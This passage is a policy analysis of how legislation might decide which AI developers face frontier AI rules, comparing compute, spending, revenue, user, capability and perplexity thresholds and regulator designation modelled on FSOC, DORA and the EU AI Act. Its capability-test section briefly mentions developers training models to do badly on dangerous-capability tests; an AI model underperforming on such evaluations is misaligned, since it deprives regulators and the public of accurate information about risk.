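| ARI | At least 10²⁶ | At least $100 million on training | Past year |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | None | Over $1 billion on AI research and development | Previous calendar year, or planned for this one |

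New York and Illinois also use 10²⁶. Like California, they use revenue only to identify "large" developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In the EU, crossing the threshold only creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that a model below the threshold can still qualify if evaluations show "high impact capabilities" or the Commission decides it has them.

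Averaged per year, the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold is $333 million for its large tier and $3.3 billion for its very large tier. Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold falls between the two, and ARI's is the lowest. But the figures aren't directly comparable, because ARI counts only training, Ball and Ramakrishnan count research and development on general-purpose AI, and the bill counts development of any kind of AI, including security and evaluation. Under the bill, a firm could in principle move into a stricter tier by spending more on safety.

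### Training compute

A threshold could use training compute as a proxy for a model's ability. Toner and Fist, who reported on a series of expert workshops in 2023, noted that more training compute usually means more ability for a given type of model. Compute is also fairly easy to define, measure and verify, and a high threshold automatically exempts small companies, which can't afford that much of it. But they doubted that a compute threshold would work on its own for long.

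A rough formula gives the total: six operations for each parameter (roughly, each weight) and each token of training text. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is above the European threshold and below the American one. A developer chooses these numbers before training starts, so it can usually tell in advance whether the law will apply.

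An inspector can check the training compute figure against the developer's records of how many chips ran and for how long. Outsiders often have to guess. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates undisclosed totals partly from benchmark scores. When it tried this method on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It thinks Anthropic probably used between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Claude Opus 4, a range that includes the American threshold.

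Ball and Ramakrishnan object that training compute is becoming a worse guide to ability. Reasoning models do better with more time to work on a question, and the compute they use while answering (inference compute) does not count as training compute. A developer can also run hundreds of small models in parallel, each well under the threshold, and get a system that rivals one large model. Better training methods can produce the same ability with less training compute.

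Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, creates a further gap. The new model can acquire much of the older one's ability with a small fraction of the compute. A developer that distills its own frontier model remains a frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act, but its safety framework must cover only its frontier models, so the distilled model could be left out. If another company buys access to the older model and trains on its outputs, the bill may not cover that company at all.

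The total also depends on what counts as training. When lawmakers first proposed compute lines, about 99 percent of training compute went into pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. By 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan report, later stages such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took an estimated 10 to 20 percent. Developers also use compute to generate synthetic training data and lose some in runs that fail. Here is how the choices could affect one invented model:

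| What the law counts | Total FLOP | Over 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 8.0 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Also reinforcement learning | 9.5 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Also generating synthetic data | 1.05 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Also a failed run | 1.25 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

The FRONTIER Act explicitly includes the first two items and does not mention the others. If states counted different items, the same model could be a frontier model in one state but not in another. Models that keep learning after release would be even harder to classify. Counting all the compute used to run them would eventually push any popular model over the threshold, but counting none of it would leave out real training.

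A company that wants to avoid the law has a reason to stay just below the threshold. Toner and Fist compare this with the US rule requiring banks to report transactions above $10,000, which led many people to split large payments into smaller ones.

### How many models will cross the compute lines?

A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and 235 by 2030, with a range of 61 to 528. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 24 models above 10²⁶ at the end of 2026 and 81 at the end of 2028. It also forecasts 165 models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028.

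So far the second forecast looks about right. Its estimate for the end of 2024 was 23 models above 10²⁵, and Epoch AI's database had 24 at that time, although the forecast took the size of the largest 2024 model from that database. Its medians imply roughly 34 models above 10²⁵ by the middle of 2025, and three or four above 10²⁶. Epoch AI's list, which seems to stop at about that time, has 33 models above 10²⁵ and two above 10²⁶. The list also has 22 models that might be above 10²⁵. The figures for the end of 2026 are harder to check because many developers don't disclose their compute. ARI wrote this year that only the largest training runs reach 10²⁶, which fits a count in the tens better than one in the hundreds.

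These forecasts count models, but a regulator supervises companies. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from 12 developers, or nearly three each. At that ratio, 30 models above 10²⁶ would come from about 11 developers, and 235 from about 85. A regulator could station a team at each of 11 companies but probably not at 85.

A compute threshold can also cover companies that are not obvious targets for rules meant for frontier AI. The list includes the Saudi oil company Aramco and Inflection AI, a start-up that lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024.

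### Development spending

Spending shows how hard a company is trying to reach the frontier, whatever technical method it uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that legislators without technical training can follow changes in companies' budgets more easily than changes in how models work.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers a company that spent more than $1 billion last year or plans to do so this year. A fast-growing new lab that spent $500 million a month would take 20 months to reach the $10 billion needed for the FRONTIER Act's very large tier, and it could train several models in that time. Under their wording, the law would cover the lab as soon as it made its spending plan.

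Auditors already check company accounts, but they would have to decide which costs belong to AI development. If a data centre trains models at night and serves customers during the day, the developer has some freedom in how it divides the bill between the two. The FRONTIER Act closes one gap by counting spending in full even if the company spreads the cost over several years in its accounts.

A company could also divide its research among several subsidiaries so that none of them reaches the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would rarely work, because banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and with so few firms at the frontier, such splitting would be easy to spot. The FRONTIER Act adds up the revenue and spending of a developer and its affiliates, but its definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary", which, read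 literally, might leave out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. A court might well reject that reading, but Congress could prevent the argument by adding the words "directly or".

Falling computing costs affect spending thresholds and compute thresholds differently. Suppose a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost $139 million. If the cost of computing halved every two years, the same run would cost $35 million after four years. A compute threshold would then cover much smaller companies, while a spending threshold would miss a company that could build the same model at the lower price. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, tried to avoid the first problem by covering only models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost at least $100 million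 in compute.

### Revenue

Revenue mainly measures whether a company can afford the duties. It is easy to check because companies already report it to tax authorities and, if publicly traded, to investors. But it is a poor measure of danger, since a lab that sells nothing can still have weights worth stealing.

The FRONTIER Act makes the measure even less relevant by counting "gross revenues" from any business. A supermarket chain's grocery sales would count, as would its affiliates' sales. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that an earlier version of the bill required even developers in the lowest tier to have more than $50 million in revenue. The current bill drops that condition, so a developer with no revenue would still have to report serious incidents if it crossed the compute threshold.

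Inflation and industry growth slowly make a revenue threshold easier to cross, but this matters little if the law also has a spending test. To stay below the threshold, a firm close to it could delay charging for a model or let a partner sell it. This would be expensive for most companies, but less so for one funded mainly by investors.

### Users and dependents

The number of users comes closer to measuring systemic exposure, the harm that would spread if one supplier failed. Toner and Fist mention as a model the EU's "Very Large Online Platform" category, which covers services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The AI Act also counts users, but only as one factor in the Commission's case-by-case decisions. The Act presumes that a model has wide reach if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use it.

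A simple count of users gives a casual chatbot user the same weight as a hospital. A better measure would be the number of essential organisations that would have to stop or cut services within, say, a day of losing the model. The developer may not know this number, because a hospital may use the model through a software supplier that buys access from a cloud company. A regulator would have to ask these organisations and trace their suppliers.

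Developers could also lower their user count by selling through resellers or choosing a narrow definition of an active user. AI agents make the count less meaningful, since one account can run thousands of them, and nobody can reliably count the users of an open-weight model. User numbers are therefore a poor way to find firms with dangerous models, especially before release, but a reasonable way to find suppliers whose failure would hurt many others.

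### Measured capability

Coverage could depend on whether tests show that a firm's models have dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon or break into a hardened network. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities. Suppose coverage would cost a firm $50 million a year, and the firm thinks a test has a 30 percent chance of finding an ability that triggers it. Running the test would then add an expected $15 million a year to its costs. The firm could avoid that expected cost by not testing, but the public would lose the information it most needs.

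They also point out that dangerous abilities may appear during training, when they are hardest to measure, and that experts disagree about which abilities matter. A law that applied only after someone had proved the danger would take effect too late to collect early evidence of it.

To fix the incentive problem, the law could use spending to decide which firms must test their models, and the test results to decide which of those firms face stricter duties. If it also treated an untested model as having the dangerous ability, a firm would gain nothing by skipping the test. King proposes a narrower change to the FRONTIER Act, under which a model could qualify by its compute or by a high score on benchmarks that the Commerce Department chose. His version would work better if the department or an independent tester ran the benchmarks. ARI would start with compute and later move to a capability-based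 definition, with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Developers could game a capability test by training a model to do badly on it. The tests also become outdated quickly, because a task that only the best model can do this year may be routine for cheap models next year. Each time this happened, the regulator would have to decide whether the ability was still dangerous now that it was common.

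### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist suggested another measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If it gave one token a probability of 1/2 and another 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had given each of them 1/4. Lower perplexity means better predictions. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

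Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not cross until they can better understand and monitor their models. These limits would pace development, but a legislature could also use perplexity to decide which firms to regulate. A perplexity threshold would still cover a lab that learned to get the same predictions from a tenth of the operations, while a compute threshold might not.

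Perplexity measures only pretraining, which limits its use as a threshold. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Any perplexity threshold that covered GPT-5.2 would therefore have covered GPT-4 or come close to it. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 also had roughly the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149.

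In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that capability scores among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 percent range of 35 to 75 percent of the frontier rate. Ivanov is unsure whether this would hold for closed models.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that a limit on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game and push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Lorica adds that reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems.

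*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a developer could game a perplexity limit. A model that never used the letter Z would give some real words a probability of zero, making its perplexity infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but catching subtler ones would require reading the training code and data and trying to bring out hidden abilities. Developers also split text into tokens differently, so their perplexity scores are not directly comparable. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set, and it could report results per character of text to account for the different tokens. They support perplexity limits as part of a wider set of measures.

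These objections are weaker against a coverage test than against a limit on progress, because a coverage test does not have to slow any firm down. A perplexity threshold could cover an efficient lab that a compute threshold had missed. It should not exempt a firm from the law, since later training can make a model with mediocre perplexity dangerous.

### Four firms under the rules

Which measure a rule uses can matter more than where it sets the threshold. The four firms below are hypothetical. Each has revenue and spending spread evenly over three years and offers its model in Europe, free of charge if it has no revenue. The retailer trained its only frontier model two years ago and now spends $30 million a year on training, while the others each spend well over $100 million.

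| Firm | Largest training run | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading lab | 5 × 10²⁶ | $40 billion | $60 billion |
| Lab with no revenue | 2 × 10²⁶ | $0 | $12 billion |
| Large retailer | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | $300 billion | $600 million |
| Efficient lab | 9.5 × 10²⁵ | $2 billion | $3.6 billion |

| Rule | Leading lab | Lab with no revenue | Large retailer | Efficient lab |
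|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SB 53, "large" developers | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| FRONTIER Act as written | Very large | Lowest tier | Lowest tier | No |
| FRONTIER Act with "or" | Very large | Very large | Very large | No |
| FRONTIER Act with spending only | Very large | Very large | Lowest tier | No |
| ARI | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

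Under the FRONTIER Act as written, the lab with no revenue falls outside both upper tiers despite spending $12 billion. It would have to report new models and serious incidents, but it would not need a safety framework, an auditor or a verifier. King noticed this gap and suggests replacing "and" with "or", so that a frontier developer is "very large" if it crosses either the revenue threshold or the spending threshold.

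That covers the lab, but also the retailer, whose ordinary sales are far above $5 billion. A company that once spent $150 million on a model would face the same checks as one that spends $20 billion a year. Congress could count only revenue from AI, but then companies would have to decide, for example, how much of the price of an office program comes from its AI features. Deleting the revenue condition would be simpler. The lab would then qualify through its spending, and the retailer would stay in the lowest tier.

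The bill would also need a narrower definition of spending, because it counts spending on AI of every kind. A retailer that spent $10 billion on warehouse robots and product-recommendation software would become "very large" after training a single frontier model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording avoids this by counting only work on models with broad abilities.

None of these changes would cover the efficient lab, because every tier of the FRONTIER Act first requires a firm to meet the compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold covers the lab only because it spends $1.2 billion a year. If the lab could do the same work for $900 million, it would fall below that threshold too. The EU's lower threshold covers all four firms, including a retailer that perhaps should not be covered.

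### Lines that can move only one way

All these thresholds will need updating, and whether they should rise or fall depends on their purpose. Toner and Fist distinguish two meanings of "frontier AI": models at the cutting edge, and models above a certain level of risk. A threshold meant to follow the cutting edge has to rise. In Epoch AI's median projection, the compute used in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, so a threshold set at the size of today's largest run would be about 1 percent of the largest run in three years. A threshold meant to catch a dangerous ability may have to fall. If better methods halved the compute needed each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take a quarter of that in two years.

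The FRONTIER Act lets the under secretary of commerce for AI security raise the thresholds but not lower them. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* also mentions only increases. Yet the bill requires the under secretary to set each threshold where it best captures the developers that present catastrophic risk, considering "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". If those advances made smaller training runs dangerous, the under secretary would have to wait for Congress to lower the threshold. King would let the compute threshold move in either direction, which seems right. An official could misuse that power to reach a disfavoured company, but the bill already requires public reasons for each review, and Congress could extend that requirement to reductions.

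Reviews would happen at least every two years, and a change could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. When the threshold needs to rise, this delay only means that some firms keep duties they no longer need. But when it needs to fall, a newly dangerous lab could stay outside the law for more than two years.

A law could instead set the threshold at 10 percent of the largest training run so far, for example, so that it rose automatically as runs grew. Epoch AI's median projection for 2030 has only about 11 notable models above such a threshold, compared with the 235 above a fixed threshold of 10²⁶. But developers often keep the size of their runs secret, so a company could not tell whether the law applied to it unless the regulator collected the figures and published the threshold. One company's larger run could also exempt its competitors. If the largest run jumped from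 10²⁷ to 10²⁸, the threshold would rise from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷, and a competitor with a run of 8 × 10²⁶ would no longer be covered, even though its model was just as dangerous as before.

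## Can a regulator designate firms one by one?

Any numerical threshold will cover some firms that don't need strict rules and miss some that do. A legislature can instead let a regulator name the firms individually. This is called designation. The law sets the criteria, such as how many organisations depend on a firm and how easily they could replace it. The regulator gathers evidence, much of it from the firm, and sends the firm a proposed decision with reasons. The firm can reply in writing or at a hearing before the decision becomes final, and can then challenge it in court. The regulator reviews the designation periodically and removes it when the reasons no longer apply.

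A regulator that designates firms one by one could cover companies that a compute or spending threshold would miss, such as one that sells a modest AI model to hundreds of hospitals. But designation takes longer than applying a threshold and gives the firm more to dispute, as American financial regulators found.

### Four American companies

The insurer AIG nearly collapsed in 2008, and the US government committed about $182 billion to rescuing it, partly because its failure would have hurt so many banks. In 2010 Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a committee of regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary. It can put a financial company that is not a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision if the company's distress or activities could threaten the country's financial stability. This requires a two-thirds vote, including the Treasury secretary's, according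 to FSOC's *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026).

The council designated AIG and GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric, in July 2013. It added the insurers Prudential that September and MetLife in December 2014. The MetLife vote was nine to one, and the dissenter, who held the council's seat for an insurance expert, had also opposed Prudential's designation. A majority without that expertise can still be right, but a council that designated AI firms would need more than one member who understood AI.

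MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge, Rosemary Collyer, cancelled its designation. She did not accept all of its arguments. The court found that MetLife did enough financial business to be eligible, Simpson Thacher's *MetLife Wins Court Ruling Removing FSOC’s “Too-Big-to-Fail” Designation* (2016) explains, but that the process had been "fatally flawed". There were three main faults:

- **The council assumed that MetLife was in trouble.** Its own guidance had promised to assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress. For MetLife, it asked only what would happen if distress occurred.
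- **It did not estimate the damage.** The guidance defined a threat to stability as one severe enough to do significant harm to the economy. The council described how losses might spread from MetLife to other firms without working out how large they would be. Collyer (2016), in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, objected that the council had ignored two of its own definitions.
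- **It refused to consider the cost to MetLife.** MetLife had argued that expensive new rules could themselves weaken the company.

A regulator can avoid some of this by following its own guidance, or by openly changing it first. The demand for a cost-benefit analysis would be harder to meet in AI. Suppose designation costs a developer $50 million a year and halves the chance of a theft of model weights that would cost society $10 billion. The benefit exceeds the cost only if the chance of theft was above 1 percent a year before designation. With no thefts on record, a regulator could not show that the chance was that high, and it would take five developers 60 years without a theft to show that it was lower. A law on AI designation should therefore tell the regulator to judge whether a theft or failure is plausible and how much harm it could do, without requiring a probability.

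### How the other three got out

General Electric announced in April 2015 that it would sell most of GE Capital. By June 2016 the lender had cut its assets by more than half and relied much less on short-term borrowing, so the council removed its designation. This would be a success for designation if the company made itself less dangerous in order to escape stricter rules, but General Electric also had commercial reasons to return to manufacturing, and we can't tell how much the designation contributed.

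The council released AIG in September 2017 and Prudential in October 2018, after the 2016 election had changed many of its members. AIG had shrunk greatly since the financial crisis, but Prudential had grown since its designation. The new administration also dropped the government's appeal in the MetLife case, so by late 2018 no company remained designated. The Federal Reserve had not finished its capital rules for designated insurers, so Prudential spent five years on the list without being subject to one of the main safeguards that designation was supposed to bring.

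Paul, Weiss' *Resistance Is Not Always Futile* (2016), a law firm's briefing, predicted that the MetLife ruling could seriously hamper future designations if it stood. FSOC has designated no other company under this power since. The ruling is only part of the reason. The council's policy has also changed with the party in the White House. Under guidance from 2019, the council would try to address a risky activity before considering whether to designate a company. In 2023, under President Biden, it dropped that order of priority so that it could respond to a threat wherever it arose.

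In March 2026 the council proposed to bring back the 2019 approach. It would first look for risky products and practices across the financial system and ask the existing regulators to act on them. It would consider designating a company only if that failed. It would then have to estimate how likely the company was to get into distress, show that the benefits justified the costs, and tell the company or its regulators what they could do to remove the threat. The threat would also have to be capable of "severe damage" to the economy. Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026) concludes that the proposal would lengthen and narrow the path to designation.

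Starting with activities makes sense when a danger is spread across many companies. A government might, for example, regulate every hacking test in which a model's safeguards are off, which would cover a small contractor such as Irregular as well as the laboratories. But this approach needs a regulator for each activity. The 2019 guidance gave activities outside any financial regulator's authority as an example of when designation might be justified, and American frontier developers are in a similar position because no federal agency routinely supervises them. Some of their risks, such as poor protection of training secrets, also belong to the company as a whole and would be hard to describe as an activity.

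### Suppliers that banks rely on

European financial regulators use designation to address many firms' dependence on a few technology suppliers, a problem closer to the one AI poses. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) and Britain's critical third parties regime, regulators supervise selected suppliers directly. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission designate models rather than companies.

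| Regime | Main criteria | Designated by December 2026 | AI developers among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Effect of a failure on financial services, importance of the firms that rely on the supplier, use in critical functions, ease of replacement | 19 suppliers | No specialist developers, but Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses |
| British critical third parties | Whether a failure or disruption could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it | 9 suppliers | No specialist developers, but the same three cloud businesses |
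| EU AI Act | Capability, size, training data and compute, autonomy and use of tools, number of users | No confirmed designation | None confirmed; models above the compute threshold come under the rules without one |

DORA began to apply in January 2025, and the three European supervisory authorities published their list of critical technology suppliers that November. They could move fairly quickly because the law prescribed a method and banks already had to keep registers of their technology contracts. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the authorities began with data from those registers. Suppliers could contest the assessment before the authorities made a final decision.

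Britain took longer to designate firms. Its regime also began in January 2025, but the first designations came 18 months later, according to HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime*. In between, a cloud failure in October 2025 disrupted many financial firms, and Parliament's Treasury Committee published a report on AI in finance. The Treasury named the British or European businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in July 2026. Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 in November. The regulators oversee only the services on which the financial system depends, not a company's other products.

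CrowdStrike is on neither list, although its faulty update disrupted banks in 2024. Criteria that stress ease of replacement may miss a supplier that is easy to replace over a few months but can do a lot of damage in one morning.

Specialist AI developers may soon join the European list, although there is no timetable. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials said that such companies were likely to meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, added that AI companies had expressed interest, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). For now, when a bank gets Claude through Amazon's cloud, the supervisors have direct powers over Amazon but not over Anthropic.

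Those powers are modest in any case. A DORA overseer can demand information, inspect a supplier and recommend changes. It can fine a supplier for obstructing its work, but not simply for rejecting a recommendation. As a last resort, national regulators can make banks stop using the supplier. That threat is least believable when the supplier is hard to replace, and being hard to replace is one of the reasons a supplier is designated. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) also reports doubts about how much control European regulators will have over American cloud groups. The same doubts would apply to most frontier AI developers, whose weights and security staff are largely in the United States.

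The AI Act's power goes further because designation brings binding duties and possible large fines. The European Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. According to the Commission's preliminary guidance, autonomy and tool use can be decisive for the models behind AI agents. Considering these factors would help with a small but dangerous agent that took little compute to train. A developer with new reasons can ask for reassessment after six months, and the Commission must publish an up-to-date list of the models covered, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52* sets out. But the Commission might need five decisions to cover a developer with five risky small models, and none of them would directly address how the company is run.

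### Would a designated firm expect a rescue?

Congress wanted FSOC to end the belief that the government would save large financial companies from failure. Critics argue that designation strengthens that belief, because it gives investors an official list of companies whose failure the government fears. If lenders charged a designated firm, but not its smaller competitors, a quarter of a percentage point less on $20 billion of debt, the firm would save $50 million a year, which could pay for a good deal of compliance.

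MetLife spent more than a year in court to get rid of its designation, and its shares rose about 5 percent on the day it won, which suggests that the discount was worth less than the burden. The AI companies interested in joining DORA seem to expect more benefit than burden. DORA's duties are lighter, and a company that sells to banks might be glad to tell them that European regulators inspect it.

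With AI, the bigger problem may be that hospitals and other customers have less reason to pay for a second supplier if they believe the government would never let a designated one shut down. British and European rules leave financial firms responsible for the risks from their own suppliers, and Britain also forbids suppliers to present designation as an official endorsement. An AI law could also require a designated developer to show that someone else could keep its essential services running for, say, 90 days if it went bankrupt. The government could then protect hospitals without rescuing the developer's shareholders.

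### A possible test for AI security

A designation test for AI should cover both dangerous laboratories and suppliers that others cannot do without. The numbers in this sketch are only examples.

| Factor | What the regulator asks | Example of a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What can the firm's best model do with its safeguards off, including models it uses only internally? | It breaks into a hardened network in most attempts |
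| Access to sensitive systems | Where can the firm's software or agents change records, move money or control equipment? | At 50 essential organisations |
| Critical dependents | How many essential organisations would have to stop or cut services within a day of losing the model? | 50 |
| Substitutability | How long would those organisations need to switch to an alternative they have tested? | More than three days for half of them |

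Scoring each factor out of ten and adding up the points would give bad results. A laboratory that kept the world's most dangerous model for its own researchers might score ten for capability and zero for everything else, while a mediocre supplier that scored five on every factor would have twice the total.

Separate routes would work better. A regulator could designate a firm for capability alone, for access alone, or for dependents and substitutability together. The last two need combining because 1,000 hospitals that can switch suppliers in an hour are in less trouble than 50 that need a month. Access needs its own route because switching suppliers is too late once a compromised agent has deleted patients' records. That route would also cover a company like CrowdStrike. If "sensitive systems" included other developers' unreleased models, a regulator could set a lower threshold for those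 models and cover a testing contractor too.

A firm's duties should depend on why the regulator designated it. A laboratory with a dangerous model needs strong protection for its weights and careful control of its tests. A hospital software supplier with an ordinary model needs to release updates gradually and help its customers keep a backup, but it doesn't need defences against foreign spies. Firms would also be able to end their designation by removing the reason for it. The supplier could do this by making it easy for hospitals to switch to a competitor, much as GE Capital ended its designation by shrinking.

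### What the regulator doesn't know

European supervisors could count banks' technology contracts because the banks had to register them. An AI regulator would lack comparable records for most hospitals, water companies and power grids. Even a register of contracts can miss indirect use. If five of 100 hospitals buy a model directly from its developer and another 60 use it through software from three other companies, a register of the hospitals' direct contracts would show only five of the 65 that depend on the model. The software companies might also change models without telling anyone.

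The financial sector has not solved this either. In November 2026, the European Central Bank recommended that financial institutions map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and arrange fallbacks, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*.

Substitutability is even harder to establish from paperwork. A hospital may have a contract with a second supplier but find that its software works badly with that supplier's model. The regulator would need results from drills in which organisations turn off their main model for a few hours. It would also need lists of the permissions that customers have given to AI agents, and test results for models that developers use only internally. Nobody collects all of this now. A legislature could require essential organisations and large developers to report it before any designations begin, which would be useful even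 if the regulator designated no firms.

### A presumption that firms can challenge

The AI Act already combines a compute threshold with individual decisions. A developer whose model crosses the threshold may argue that the model should be an exception to the presumption of systemic risk. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the developer has to prove this, and the Commission considers how far the model exceeds the threshold and anything else that affects its capabilities. If the Commission rejects the argument, the developer remains subject to the stricter duties, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*.

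Under a presumption, a firm no longer benefits from delay, because its duties start when it crosses the threshold. It therefore wants a quick decision and has a strong reason to supply the evidence. By contrast, FSOC took 17 months from the start of its final review of MetLife to the designation, and MetLife had no extra duties during that time. A presumption also requires fewer decisions. If 11 developers cross the threshold and two object, and the regulator wants to add three firms from below it, the regulator has to write five decisions, compared with 14 if it designated every firm individually.

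A rebuttable threshold can also be lower than a fixed one, because firms it covers by mistake can show that they should be exempt. The EU's compute threshold covers all four invented firms that differed so much under the American rules. The large retailer could show that its two-year-old model is now far behind and that no essential organisation depends on it. The efficient lab probably could not show anything similar and would stay covered.

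The evidence for releasing a firm from the rules should concern what its model can do without safeguards and who depends on it. The regulator should not accept the safeguards themselves as a reason, because a developer could prove that its filters stop all dangerous requests, leave the regime, and then weaken the filters once no rule requires them. The law would also need a deadline for the regulator's decision, perhaps 90 days, and a right of appeal to a court. Otherwise the presumption may become impossible to rebut in practice, because officials will be blamed if they release a firm that later causes a disaster, but probably not if they keep a harmless firm under the rules.
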